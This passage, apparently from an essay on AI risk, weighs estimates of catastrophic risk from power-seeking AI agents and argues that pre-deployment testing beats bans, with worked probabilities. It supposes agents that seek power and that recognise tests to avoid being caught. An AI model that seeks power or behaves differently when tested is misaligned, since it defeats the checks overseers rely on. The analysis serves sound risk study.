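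People who disagree about the size of the risk can also agree that some measures are worth taking. Suppose a measure would remove the same share of the risk whichever estimate is right. If it costs less than a fifth of the most that Carlsmith's original 5% estimate would justify spending, it is also worth its cost at the superforecasters' 1%. At the 0.2% that comes from multiplying the superforecasters' medians, it would have to cost less than about a twenty-fifth of that maximum.

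Tarsney's premise about deployment suggests a reply to Thorstad. If agents with most goals would tend to seek power, and developers can't reliably tell whether training has removed the tendency, then developers shouldn't be *extremely* confident that a new agent is free of it. That uncertainty is a reason for caution. In the testing example, the tests are worthwhile unless the developer is more than 95% confident that the agents won't seek power.

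The reply is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't give a probability. We may be unable to rule something out whether its probability is 5% or 0.005%, but the tests are worth running only at 5%. The reply also relies on the default tendency that Thorstad and Gallow dispute. If their criticisms are right, developers have less reason to suspect that a new agent will seek power.

Uncertainty about whether an agent will seek power is a better reason for measures that reduce the uncertainty, such as testing, than for a ban. A test can show that a particular agent is dangerous while leaving people free to use safe ones, whereas a ban prevents people from using an agent whether or not it would have done any harm. The reassurance from a passed test depends on how often the test catches dangerous agents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is disposed to seek power, and that testing reveals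 this disposition in 40% of the agents that have it. If the agent passes, the chance falls only to about 6%. If such agents can recognise tests and only 5% of them are caught, the chance after a pass is still about 9.5%.
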